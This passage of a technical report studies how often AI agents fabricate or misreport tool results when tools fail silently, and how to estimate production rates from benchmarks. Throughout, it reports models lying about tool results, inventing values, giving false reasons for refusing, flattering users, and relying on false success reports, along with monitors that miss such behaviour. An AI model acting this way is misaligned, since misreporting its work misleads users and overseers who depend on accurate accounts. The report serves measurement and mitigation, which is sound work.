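A fixed factor applies only if α is 1, so that doubling the test rate doubles the production rate. If α were 0.5, the test rate would have to quadruple for the production rate to double. The values of α and β that best matched GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were used to estimate GPT-5.4's production rate from its test rate. Because zero has no logarithm, 0.5 was first added to every failure count.

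Each line therefore rests on only three points and has two parameters. Refitting the published rates gives an α of about 0.4 for harassment and about −1 for sexual content, because the models that did worse on the sexual content test happened to do better in use. GPT-5.4 did worse on that test than GPT-5.2, so the curve implied that the production rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000 turns, but it rose to 110.2. The slope for violent wrongdoing is also negative. Failing more test prompts is unlikely to make a model safer, so the negative slopes are probably accidents of a tiny sample.

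Seven of the nine estimates for GPT-5.4 were still within a factor of about 2.1 of the real rate. The exceptions were the two categories with a test rate of zero, where the curve gave 0.7 per 100,000 for non-violent wrongdoing (the real rate was 11.4) and 0.1 for extremism (the real rate was 4.6). The 0.7 estimate suggests that the non-violent test had roughly 300 prompts, and a model that fails one such prompt in 500 would have a better than even chance of passing all 300. For extremism, all three earlier models had also scored zero, so the curve contained no information about how their behaviour differed.

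An error of a factor of two is often larger than the change in production rates between models. The fitted estimates predicted the outcomes better than GPT-5.2's production rates did in only four of the nine categories, each time by a small margin. The comparison is also generous to the fit, because Williams and colleagues improved it by correcting an error after seeing the outcomes.

Some operators only need to know whether a new model is better or worse than the last. Across three successive releases, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which a production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The test rate moved in the same direction in seven of them. Three of the six misses involved extremism, where the test rate stayed at zero. In the other ten cases, the test rate matched the direction of change seven times, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in six.

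All of these results concern prohibited content. Williams and colleagues also measured how often GPT-5.4 lied about its tools and fabricated facts in real-world use, but they had no Challenging Prompts for either behaviour, so they did not fit a curve. The slopes for harassment or hate cannot be used to estimate real-world fabrication rates.

### Building a test from past failures

The ratio between the test rate and the production rate changes from model to model. Suppose an old model fails on 50 of 100,000 production turns, and its developer makes those 50 turns into a test. A new model fails on 20 of them and on 30 turns that the old model handled well. The test failure rate has dropped from 100% to 40%, but the production rate is still 50 per 100,000.

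The new model's production rate has two parts:

(0.05% × 40%) + (99.95% × 0.03%) ≈ 0.02% + 0.03% = 0.05%

The test measures only the new model's 40% failure rate on the turns it includes. It contains none of the turns on which the old model did well, and in this example those turns produce most of the new model's failures. The ratio of test rate to production rate is 2,000 for the old model and 800 for the new one. An operator who applied the old ratio to the new model would estimate 20 failures per 100,000 production turns instead of the actual 50.

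The test rate can fall even if nobody changes the model. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so some failures happen by chance. Suppose each of 100 turns has an even chance of causing a failure. About 50 will fail on the first run. If the developer puts those 50 in a test and reruns the same model, only about 25 will fail, because each turn still has an even chance of causing a failure.

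OpenAI builds some of its tests in roughly this way. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two tests, on mental health and emotional reliance, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models had handled badly. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 failed 72.7% of the mental-health test and 49.3% of the emotional-reliance test. An October version, trained to do better in such conversations, failed 7.4% and 2.4%, reductions of 90% and 95%. But OpenAI estimated that the update reduced responses that fell short of what it wanted by only 65% to 80% overall. Choosing test cases that earlier models had handled badly would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap may also reflect differences in the conversations the two measures cover.

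Improvement measured on past failures can still be real. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for its August update, reports tests of factual accuracy on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. The reduction was about as large on a second set, which OpenAI describes as representative of conversations that depend heavily on facts, so the selection of flagged conversations probably explains little of the gain. But OpenAI warns that these error rates do not reflect how common errors are in production.

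The same system card includes a discrepancy in the opposite direction. In a test with simulated, adversarial users, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe responses about self-harm in 9.9% of messages, three times the 3.3% for the previous model. In online experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and it plans to investigate the difference. Dividing both test rates by the same constant would have implied that the rate in real use had also tripled.

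An operator that collects the prompts that led to fabrications in its own logs and reruns them after every update has also built a test from past failures. The test can show whether the new model repeats the old mistakes, but the operator needs a fresh sample of ordinary traffic to find new ones.

### Deception with a broken browsing tool

OpenAI has also published rates, both in testing and in use, for behaviour much closer to fabrication. In its broken-tools test, a model gets questions that require web browsing, but every call to the browsing tool returns an error. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. To estimate the rate in use, OpenAI had another model read the reasoning and responses in large samples of ChatGPT traffic.

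OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both rates for o3 and GPT-5, and the update gives them for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The GPT-5 series rates are for the versions that reason before answering.

| Model | Deceptive answers with a broken tool | Deceptive responses in ChatGPT traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61% | 4.8% | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | 11% | 2.1% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.4% | 7.7% | 1.2 |
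| GPT-5.2 | 9.1% | 1.6% | 5.7 |

Between o3 and GPT-5, the test rate fell by a factor of 5.5, but the rate in traffic fell by a factor of only 2.3. This may be partly because OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks with disabled or failing tools and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. That training resembled the test, while deception in traffic takes many other forms. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the test rate hardly changed, while the rate in traffic fell by almost 80%.

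OpenAI's other deception tests are no better guides to that fall. Deception rose from 17.6% to 25.6% on impossible coding tasks. On questions about images that OpenAI had removed, it rose from 34.1% to 54%, and from 34.3% to 88.8% when the prompt required a strict format such as a single integer. OpenAI attributes part of this to the model prioritizing the format over admitting that it had no image.

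In one test, the deception rate did fall along with the rate in production traffic. It dropped from 11.8% to 5.4% on prompts resembling traffic that had previously led models to deceive. These rates are 1.5 and 3.4 times the corresponding rates in traffic, whereas the ratios for prohibited content ranged from 61 to 1,234. An operator who divided 5.4% by the harassment ratio of 331 would have estimated that about 0.016% of responses in traffic were deceptive, but OpenAI measured 1.6%.

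The rates measured in traffic are also imperfect. OpenAI tested its monitoring model on an internal dataset before GPT-5's release. The model caught 84% of the deceptive conversations, and 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive. The two system cards report rates from different samples of traffic, so comparisons between them are rough.

A more serious difficulty is that the broken-tools test and OpenAI's traffic count cover different behaviors. The traffic count includes invented citations, overconfidence and false claims of background work, as well as lies about tools. Williams and colleagues measured a narrower category, in which the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result and attributes it to a tool. They found 65 such responses per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2. Dividing GPT-5.2's broken-tools rate by this rate gives a ratio of 140 instead of 5.7. The narrower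 category is closer to fabrication as defined here, but its rate is still a share of all turns, including those in which the model used no tool or the tool worked.

The sample also leaves out many of the settings in which companies run agents. It excludes traffic from OpenAI's API, enterprise product and coding agent, as well as conversations with attached files. Even a ratio that is reliable for ChatGPT might not apply to a bank's account assistant.

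The broken-tools test adds evidence that signalling a failure with an explicit error does not keep every model honest, even when only one tool is broken. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest responses when gemini-2.5-flash received an error message, but the GPT-5 models were deceptive in 9% to 11% of cases and o3 in 61%.

### Factual errors with and without the web

Operators may also try to scale the results of closed-book tests, in which a model answers from memory. OpenAI ran SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, on four models without web access. It also checked the same models' answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with browsing available. The last two columns come from an OpenAI chart.

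| Model | Wrong answers on SimpleQA | Wrong claims in ChatGPT answers | ChatGPT answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 (main) | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% |

On SimpleQA, o3 and the main GPT-5 model differ by one percentage point, but o3's ChatGPT answers contained a major error almost twice as often as GPT-5's. When answering from memory, the thinking version of GPT-5 made only slightly fewer errors than o3, but with browsing it made 78% fewer major errors. The graders make mistakes (human reviewers agreed with the grader for ChatGPT answers on 75% of claims), but the larger problem is that answering with a search tool takes different skills from answering from memory.

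A model's closed-book error rate also depends on how often it declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly, declined 52% and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly, declined 1% and got 75% wrong. With web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini might attempt many of the questions it had declined, and how many it got wrong would depend on the search results and how well it used them.

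Proportional scaling sometimes works. OpenAI tested GPT-4o and the main GPT-5 model for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, using messages that resembled production traffic. The score fell by 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5. In early live experiments, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The test and live results may have been similar because the test messages resembled real traffic, though one successful comparison is not much evidence.

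A forced-failure benchmark can't match how often tools fail in ordinary traffic, because its tools fail every time. If failures in the test and in use are otherwise alike, the correct multiplier for the test rate is the frequency of tool failures in use, which differs between deployments. Each operator has to measure that frequency in its own system, including silent failures that produce no error.

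## Measuring how often tools fail silently

Monitoring software classifies calls by their status codes, so the error log, where an operator would normally look up the failure frequency, records silent failures as successes. When the bank's account service returns `#Zx!!` with the status "ok", the log records the call as successful.

*You Can REST Now* (2024) describes a program that generates test requests for public APIs (interfaces through which software queries a service). In one extreme case, the Bored API answered all 1,562 requests with success codes, but the response messages showed that 524 of the requests, about a third, had failed. A log of status codes would have shown no errors. Real users would send fewer bad requests than a test program, but such a log would miss their failures too.

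An operator can detect some of these failures by reading the response as well as its status. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP, a tool's error usually arrives in a response whose outer status indicates success, with a field named `isError` set to true, so a monitor that reads only the outer status misses it. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, deliberately caused 21 failures on ten MCP servers. Machine-readable fields identified 18 of them, and only the response text mentioned a failure in the other three. Reading both the fields and the text would catch all 21, but it wouldn't catch a corrupted balance that arrives without an error message.

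### What to count

Tools in one deployment can differ widely, so the operator should estimate a rate for each tool and weight it by the tool's share of the traffic:

failure frequency = sum over all tools of (share of calls that go to the tool × share of those calls that fail)

Suppose an agent sends 90% of its calls to an account service that fails silently 0.1% of the time, and 10% to a people search that fails silently 5% of the time (these figures are invented). Weighting each tool's rate by its share of calls gives an overall silent failure rate of 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%. A simple average of the two rates would give 2.55%, more than four times the correct figure.

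The operator needs the same calculation for each type of failure, because fabrication rates differ so much between types. Anyone who confirms a silent failure should therefore record whether the value was missing, corrupted, redacted, out of date or truncated. Estimating each type's share of failures takes more data than estimating the overall frequency. If 8 of 20 confirmed failures are truncations, the 95% interval for truncation's share runs from about 19% to 64%.

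Plausible but wrong values should be counted separately. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) examines services that ignore part of a request, such as a misnamed filter, and answer a broader question. In one case the returned count was 691 times too large. An agent that passes on such a count misinforms the user, but this is not fabrication as defined here, because the tool did return the number. It would be fabrication under Kaynar and colleagues' wider definition. The rates Sethi and colleagues measured for unusable payloads don't apply to such errors.

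### True and false empty results

Empty results are especially hard to classify because an empty list is often the right answer. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 lookups return nothing, 20 of them because the lookup failed (all invented figures). An agent that replies "No records found" to every empty result misinforms the user 20 times, or in 2% of empty results and 0.2% of all lookups. In a benchmark, every empty payload is a failure by design, so the same replies would give a fabrication rate of 100% under Singh's definition.

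An operator who counted all 1,000 empty results as failures would overestimate the number by a factor of 50. Some benchmarks also treat empty results as errors. *MCPToolBench++* (2025) lists "Empty Result" among the errors behind failed search calls. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects empty responses as faults and gives "No results" as their realistic source, though a search that finds nothing may have worked correctly.

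Even when the request is known, it can be unclear whether a tool failed. In *Testing Real-World Healthcare IoT Application* (2023), testers searched for a user with an incorrect date of birth, and the service returned status 200 and an empty list. The paper lists this as a fault. That is right if the date was invalid and the service should have rejected it, but an empty list may be correct if the date was just someone else's.

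When a query returns no records, Li and colleagues recommend running it again without its filter. This shows whether the filter removed the records, but not whether it should have. A filter can return nothing because no records match or because it contains a term the service does not recognise. The comparison is strong evidence of failure only when the filter has removed an implausible number of records, such as every vice president in a large directory.

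A better test is whether the term ever returns anything. Li and colleagues tried many plausible terms in one vendor's "department" field. `hr` and `it` returned people, while `human_resources` and `engineering` returned zero rows with status 200. An operator who lists the terms that return nothing can search the log for them and count many of the false empties without reviewing each one. Reviewing a random sample by hand is less efficient. In the invented example, a sample of 100 empty results would contain two failed lookups on average, with about a 12% chance of containing none.

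### Finding the other silent failures

The easiest check compares each payload with the tool's declared schema, a machine-readable list of the fields it should return and their types. This would catch `#Zx!!` in a field reserved for numbers, or a record with no balance. It would miss `#Zx!!` in a text field and would accept last month's balance. Rules learned from past responses are no better at spotting plausible wrong numbers. Dip and colleagues tested such rules about expected types, ranges and relations between fields, which flagged 3.5% of the runs with a wrong count and 6.2% of the runs without a fault.

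Checking a request against a schema works better when the schema lists the legal values, because the harness can reject an invalid one before it reaches the service. Few schemas list them, and Li and colleagues found that only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in public API documents had any rule that software could check. Checking parameter names against a complete list would not catch a mistyped date, because the parameter's name is still valid.

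*Probe queries* have known answers, so nobody has to judge what a payload should look like. The bank could create a test account with a fixed balance and query it every few minutes, and any other balance would certainly be a failure. But this probe tests only one record, so it would miss corruption in older accounts. It could also keep passing after the database broke if the tool returned a stored copy of the balance.

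Repeating a real call can reveal intermittent faults, but not a fault that returns the same wrong value each time, such as an ignored filter. Live data also change between calls. One query by Li and colleagues returned 3,216,043 records and, two calls later, 3,216,042. Five of the 47 queries they repeated immediately gave a different result. The operator therefore has to measure normal variation before treating a mismatch as a failure. A second source, such as the bank's ledger, can expose a consistent error unless both systems copied the same bad record. When the two disagree, someone still has to find out which is wrong.

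When there is no second source, related queries to the same service can partly substitute for one. Dip and colleagues checked whether the counts of records that do and don't meet a condition add up to the total. In an invented example, a catalogue holds 150 liver samples, 60 from women and 90 not. A working service returns 60 and 90. If the service ignores the filter for sex, it returns 150 both times, and the counts sum to 300 instead of 150. The researchers also changed a filter's value to see whether the count changed. This second check caught 26 of 28 filter names that services had ignored.

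These comparisons can also mislead. If a service doesn't recognise `vice_president`, it may return zero people for the term and everyone for its opposite, so the two counts still add up to the total. Samples with no recorded sex may be missing from both the male and female counts, which would make a working service look faulty. No consistency check can detect that the agent asked for the wrong thing. When Li and colleagues requested certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" cars in all 23 attempts, because the documentation mentioned only "used or new". The service returned plausible listings that didn't answer the user's question.

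The operator can detect some out-of-date data by comparing the payload's timestamp with the current time, and some truncated data by comparing the number of rows with the reported total or the usual number. A result with exactly 1,000 rows may be truncated, because many services limit the number of rows per page. But some payloads have no timestamp, or have one that records when the service sent the response rather than when the data was last updated. A normal row count also doesn't guarantee that the rows are the right ones.

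These checks only look for faults that someone anticipated. A hand audit of randomly chosen successful calls can find others, because the reviewer looks up the right answer independently. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited scientific databases in ToolUniverse, a collection of research tools for agents, partly by comparing what an agent received with the databases' own websites. They found that the API for one biological model returned no organism, although other pages of the database's website displayed it.

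Of the 91 confirmed failures, 52 were traced to the APIs and 25 to the *wrappers*, the code that connects an API to the agent. An operator can find wrapper failures more easily by comparing the raw API response with what the wrapper passed to the agent.

Hand audits are slow, and the right answer may change before the reviewer looks it up. Combining the audit with automatic checks makes better use of reviewers' time. In an invented example, the checks flag 1,000 of 100,000 successful calls, and reviewers confirm 60 failures in a random sample of 200 flagged calls. That implies about 300 failures among all the flagged calls. If reviewers also examine 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged calls and find one failure, that implies about 99 more, for a total of about 400, or 0.4%. Because the estimate for unflagged calls rests on a single failure, its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 550 failures, so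 further reviewing should go mainly to calls that passed every check.

### How many probes, and which ones

A run of successful probes puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If each call fails with probability p, the chance that n independent probes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 3,000 probes:

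(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

If no probe fails silently, the upper limit on the silent failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of probes. An operator who wants a limit of 0.01% therefore needs about 30,000 probes without a failure. With 3,000 probes, the limit is about 0.1% if none fail and about 0.16% if one does. Even at 0.1%, a service that makes 100,000 calls a day could have 100 silent failures a day.

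If the check detects only half of the silent failures, the upper limit on the true rate after 3,000 clean results rises to about 0.2%. Repeating queries can also raise the limit. If the operator sends 30 different queries 100 times each, and whether a query fails depends only on its wording, the operator has tested 30 cases, not 3,000, and the upper limit is about 10%. Sending all the probes in one quiet hour would also reveal little about failures under heavy load.

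Probes must also resemble the queries that the agent sends. Li and colleagues gave twelve models tasks in ordinary English and ran the resulting queries on live services. For the "department" field, the documentation gave only one example, `executive`, out of at least 18 accepted terms. All 88 attempts to use that field failed silently. For two fields whose accepted terms the documentation listed in full, 9 of 178 attempts failed. An engineer who copied `executive` into 3,000 probes would wrongly conclude that the department filter almost never fails for the agents.

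The safest source of probes is the agent's own log. The operator can replay a random sample of past calls and check the results. Random sampling means each tool and type of query appears about as often as in real traffic. This works for lookups but not for calls that change something, since replaying a payment, for example, would make it again.

The operator should also repeat the measurement after switching models. When Li and colleagues exposed all twenty parameters of one service, two models filled in a parameter on every call even though they could not have known its value, while five others never filled it in. Such guesses can cause failures, so the same tools may fail more often with one model than with another.

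### Published failure frequencies

Signalled failures are easier to count than silent ones, and some operators publish figures. *What 4,187 Production AI Agent Tool Calls Reveal* covers 13 days in August 2026 at Aident AI, which sells software that connects agents to outside services. Of the 4,187 calls in the sample, 910 (21.7%) failed. In 131 of these failures, the user lacked credits, had not connected the service or had not approved a risky action. The other 779 failures were 18.6% of all calls. The daily failure rate ranged from 5.5% to 47.8%, so even Aident AI could not safely use one day's rate to predict another's.

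Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, report much higher reliability at Cursor, which makes a coding agent. They say that after a concentrated effort to fix errors, all tool calls reached at least "2 or often 3 9s" of reliability (99% or 99.9% success). At face value, Aident AI's failure rate is at least 20 times Cursor's, but Heule and Katz don't publish the counts or define which errors their figure includes. Cursor's agent also works largely with a user's own files, whereas Aident AI's calls went to 32 outside integrations. This difference may explain much of the gap.

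Two other figures don't measure errors per tool call. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on monitoring data from more than a thousand companies, reports errors in 5% of calls to language models in February 2026 and 2% in March. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 MCP servers chosen at random from one part of the official registry. Of these, 37.5% failed to complete the opening exchange of messages, and another 13.3% required credentials. An operator would notice a server that never starts and remove it, so the share of such servers is a poor guide to how often calls fail in a working product. Gupta's benchmark uses fault rates of up to 30% of calls, but those rates were chosen for the test.

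The causes of signalled failures vary by tool. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of agents on realistic tasks, missing files or paths caused 59.5% of failed calls to file tools but only 27.3% of failed calls to command-line tools, where faulty commands were the main cause. The logged error rate also doesn't reliably show which tasks failed. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed tasks, and attributed this to agents generally recovering from individual errors.

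For silent failures, the published counts come from requests that researchers expected to cause trouble.

| What the researchers tried | Silent failures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed values, where the schema contained the rule | 0 of 111 calls | Li and colleagues |
| Malformed values, where only the written description contained the rule | 44 of 61 calls | Li and colleagues |
| Plausible but wrong filter names | 10 of 15 APIs | Dip and colleagues |
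| Requests for more records per page than the service allows | 6 of 14 APIs | Dip and colleagues |
| Suspected defects in scientific tools | 91 of 198 test cases | Singh and colleagues |

These studies show that silent failures occur in many real services, and Li and colleagues' comparison points to a major cause. But the counts can't be used as failure frequencies, just as a benchmark's fabrication rate can't be used as a deployment rate. To estimate a failure rate from the 44 of 61 (72%), an operator would also need to know how often the agent sends that kind of malformed value. If, hypothetically, 1% of calls contained one, about 0.7% of calls would fail silently from this cause alone. The sample is also not random. It covers cheap, read-only services available through Monid, a gateway run by a company the researchers are affiliated with.

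No one appears to have published an estimate of the share of production tool calls that fail silently. Li and colleagues say they know of no study of how common it is for services to ignore invalid parameters, which is only one cause of silent failure. The operators' figures count any silent failures as successes. Aident AI itself cautions that a successful status does not show that the agent supplied the right arguments or completed the user's task.

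An operator can't infer the rate of silent failures from the rate of signalled errors. In a hypothetical example, two services each receive 10,000 requests, 100 of them malformed. One service rejects all 100, so its log shows a 1% error rate and it has no silent failures from this cause. The other ignores the parts it doesn't recognize and returns a result anyway, so its log shows no errors even though it has failed silently 100 times.

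## Adjusting the benchmark rate to a particular deployment

Once the bank has measured how often its account service fails, and in what form, it needs the conditional fabrication rate of its own agent. Published rates were measured on other agents, and a different prompt, harness or model can change the rate, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, even when the failure is identical. The published experiments suggest which of these differences matter, but an operator can't combine their results into a correction formula. The bank can get a better estimate by injecting failures into its own agent.

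### Prompts and frameworks

Sethi and colleagues gave gemini-2.5-flash failed lookups under several system prompts, three of which came from agent frameworks (ready-made harnesses that developers build on).

| Prompt | Dishonest responses | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with no instruction about tool results | 10.17% | Live |
| Deployment prompt | 14.10% | Live |
| Deployment prompt, more strongly worded | 12.06% | Live |
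| Deployment prompt with an OK or FAILED line | 0.87% | Live |
| smolagents (framework) | 12.06% | Live |
| LlamaIndex (framework) | 13.41% | Transcript |
| CrewAI (framework) | 24.67% | Transcript |

The deployment prompt's instruction to rely on the returned value can't fully explain the dishonest responses. A model could read it as an order to give some value, but the more strongly worded version produced slightly fewer dishonest responses. Sethi and colleagues argue that the prompts offer no alternative to answering. None of the nine framework prompts they examined includes instructions for when a tool fails, and CrewAI's, which had the highest rate, has the firmest requirement for a final answer.

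CrewAI's 24.67% is not directly comparable with the 14.10%. In the live tests, the model called the tool itself and could retry. In the CrewAI and LlamaIndex tests, it responded once to a transcript in which the call had already failed, and some questions fell outside the tool's purpose. These differences may explain part of the gap.

The largest effect came from adding an instruction to the deployment prompt. It requires the model to begin its answer with a line declaring the retrieval OK or FAILED, and it lists what counts as a failure, such as an error, an empty result or a redacted value. Of the 688 answers, 92 improved and one got worse. With this instruction, 0.87% of responses were dishonest, compared with 6.54% when the prompt told the model to check the tool's result but gave it no named way to report failure. The list covers most of the defects in the test, so the instruction may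 be less effective against defects it doesn't mention, such as a table with missing rows. Every payload in the test was unusable, so the test doesn't measure how often the instruction leads a model to reject good data.

A prompt can also change the kind of dishonesty. When Singh added a passage about protecting privacy and not sharing restricted information, unfaithful refusals rose from 0.25% of valid responses to 3.95%. The 0.25% represents a single response, so the 16-fold increase is much less certain than the new rate (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%). Nine of the 15 unfaithful refusals followed requests for medical records. The test contained only 32 such requests, so the model gave a false reason for refusing at least 28% of them, while the financial and inventory tools produced no unfaithful refusals. A hospital and a warehouse that used the same safety wording would need very different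 adjustments. Singh doesn't report how the wording changed the fabrication rate, so the total share of dishonest answers may have risen or fallen.

### Reasoning and safeguards

Kaynar and colleagues reran their faulty tasks with one change to the agents at a time.

| Version of the agent | Fabricated, all faults | Fabricated, truncated results | Correct, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.3% | 38.3% | 45.6% |
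| No written reasoning | 25.6% | 52% | 45.5% |
| Honesty instruction | 13.7% | 40% | 44.9% |
| Monitor with code-only final checks | 13.4% | 40.7% | 54.7% |
| Full monitor | 10.8% | 32.1% | 56.3% |

The honesty instruction tells the agent to report when data is unavailable and never invent a value. It helped most after explicit errors. For example, it reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% when the system denied access to a file. It didn't help with truncated results, because an agent can't report missing rows it hasn't noticed.

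The monitor is a second, stronger model that watches for errors and can send the agent corrections. Before the answer is sent, code also checks whether its main values appear in the tool outputs and recomputes simple totals. The agent may revise a rejected answer once. Both checks miss most problems caused by truncated results. These results contain no error message, and the monitor did not act in 224 of 324 such runs for that reason. A total of $32,000 from half a table passes the code check because it matches the rows the agent received. An operator whose tools mostly fail by truncation should expect such a monitor to reduce fabrication by about a sixth, rather than by the overall figure of more than a third.

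Another option is to change the payload before the model receives it. In the payload experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, the fabrication rate was 35.2% after partial data and 16.0% after a notice that the data were unavailable. A harness that replaced truncated data with such a notice might therefore halve the rate for those calls, but it would have to detect the truncation first. The benefit also depends heavily on the model. The notice lowered DeepSeek-V4's rate from 25% to zero, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 37% to 33%.

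### The harness

Gurram traced most of the results that models reported without a tool call to the harness, which let a model write its request and its answer together. The parser (the code that reads the model's output) checked for a final answer first and, if it found one, ended the run without sending the request. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which proprietary models made no tool call.

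Such a harness can make a weak agent look robust. Gurram planted a wrong value in each agent's first tool request, but Gemini-2.0-Flash rarely sent one, so its error rate, already 95%, hardly changed. The same models behaved differently with other interfaces. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, where the model sends requests separately from its text. Listing each tool's parameters raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on clean runs from 28.2% to 54.5%.

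Harnesses also affect scores on ordinary tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models. But the effect isn't always large. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses, and the choice of harness explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its coding task. Small tests can also exaggerate the effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 percentage points, but that was four tasks out of 15, and rerunning another model in an unchanged harness moved its score by 13 points.

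These four studies measured task success, so they provide no correction for fabrication. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to fabrication. In one test, an airline's tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not, which an agent could discover by reading the reservation again. Agents relied on the false report in 76 of 115 runs when the interface included a cue that prompted them to reread the reservation, and in all 115 when the cue was removed. This isn't fabrication as defined here, because the tool did report success, but it suggests that a small detail of the interface can determine whether an agent notices a silent failure.

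### Simulated tools

Most of these experiments used simulated tools, and a model might behave differently with real ones. Gurram's pilot gave models the same tasks with both kinds of tool. Models fabricated a result and made no successful call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones. The 95% interval for the change from simulated to real tools runs from a fall of 5.6 percentage points to a rise of 1.2.

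Gurram decided in advance to treat the two conditions as equivalent if their rates differed by less than 10 points, a generous margin for a rate of 13.8%. GPT-4.1 did not meet even that standard. Its rate fell from 23.8% to about 15% with real tools. But in 23 of the 33 pairs with different outcomes, the model had chosen whether to call a tool before any tool ran, so chance probably explains much of the difference. The pilot also didn't feed the models faulty payloads, so it can't show whether stubs change the fabrication rate after a silent failure.

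### Forced calls, retries and models

Sethi and colleagues forced the model to call the tool, but most products let the model decide whether to call it. When Soni let 19 models decide, they failed to make a valid call on 12% to 29% of the questions that required one. Forcing the call includes such questions in the conditional rate, which could raise or lower it depending on how the model handles them.

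Retry rules matter mainly for signalled failures. In the forced lookups, every retry failed, and Soni's models could not call a tool again after the first result. In Gupta's benchmark, where many faults were temporary, a simple agent recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered. A deployment whose timeouts usually clear on the second attempt should therefore have a lower conditional rate for timeouts than a test with permanent timeouts. This adjustment doesn't apply to silent failures, because agents rarely repeat a call that appears to have worked.

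A test may also block repairs that a deployed agent could make. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. DeepSeek-V4 solved 9.7% of the tasks involving a locked file with that block and 81.9% without it. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 4.2% even without the block. A bank would probably keep the block, in which case the results measured with it apply.

The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. Switching from the neutral to the deployment prompt raised fabrication by 5.5 points for gemini-2.5-flash but by 17.5 points for the smaller gemini-2.5-flash-lite. The increase was 6.2 points for gpt-oss-120b and 15.3 for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. These results suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to the prompt, but in general size is a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Llama-3.1-70B ignored the tool's result on 11.2% of Soni's questions, while Qwen2.5-72B,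 which is almost the same size, ignored it on 2.0%. Recent models can differ even more. In the reservation test by He and colleagues, gpt-5.6-luna relied on the false report in one of 29 runs and gpt-5.6-terra in all 25.

### Why the effects can't be multiplied

Gupta advises operators to multiply benchmark scores by a "reliability factor", so that an accuracy of 90% becomes 70–80% in production. Gupta's experiments used simulated tools and faults, and the paper contains no production data to confirm the factor. Multiplying the effects described above can also produce impossible rates. CrewAI's dishonest rate was 1.75 times the rate under the deployment prompt, and removing written reasoning multiplied fabrication by 1.48. Applying both multipliers to the 45.3% dishonesty rate after a redacted value under the deployment prompt would give 117%.

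Multiplication also gives wrong estimates when the result is a possible rate. Adding the OK or FAILED line to the deployment prompt reduced dishonesty to 6.2% of its previous level. Sethi and colleagues added the same line to the three framework prompts, so we can compare the multiplied estimates with the measured rates.

| Framework prompt | Without the line | Estimate by multiplying | Measured with the line |
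|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (half of the subject areas) | 28.29% | 1.7% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 0.8% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 0.7% | 5.81% |

The line helped in every case, but the measured rates were about 3.5 to 8 times the estimates.

Safeguards can also overlap. The honesty instruction alone lowered fabrication by 3.6 points, and the full monitor alone lowered it by 6.5. If they prevent different fabrications, using both would reduce the rate from 17.3% to 7.2%. If the monitor already catches everything the instruction prevents, the rate would be 10.8%, the same as with the monitor alone. Applying the monitor's proportional reduction to the rate left after the instruction gives 8.6%, which assumes that the monitor works equally well on the remaining fabrications. The true rate is likely higher, because more of those fabrications would come from truncated data, and the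 monitor often misses that kind.

An average effect may be in the wrong direction for a particular failure. Overall, the smolagents prompt had a slightly lower dishonest rate than the deployment prompt. Its rate was 4.7% compared with 14.0% for payloads with a missing field, but 10.5% compared with 3.5% for truncated responses. These differences are only eight and six responses out of 86. Even so, an operator whose tools mostly truncate their responses would have no good reason to lower the estimate.

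### Injecting faults into one's own agent

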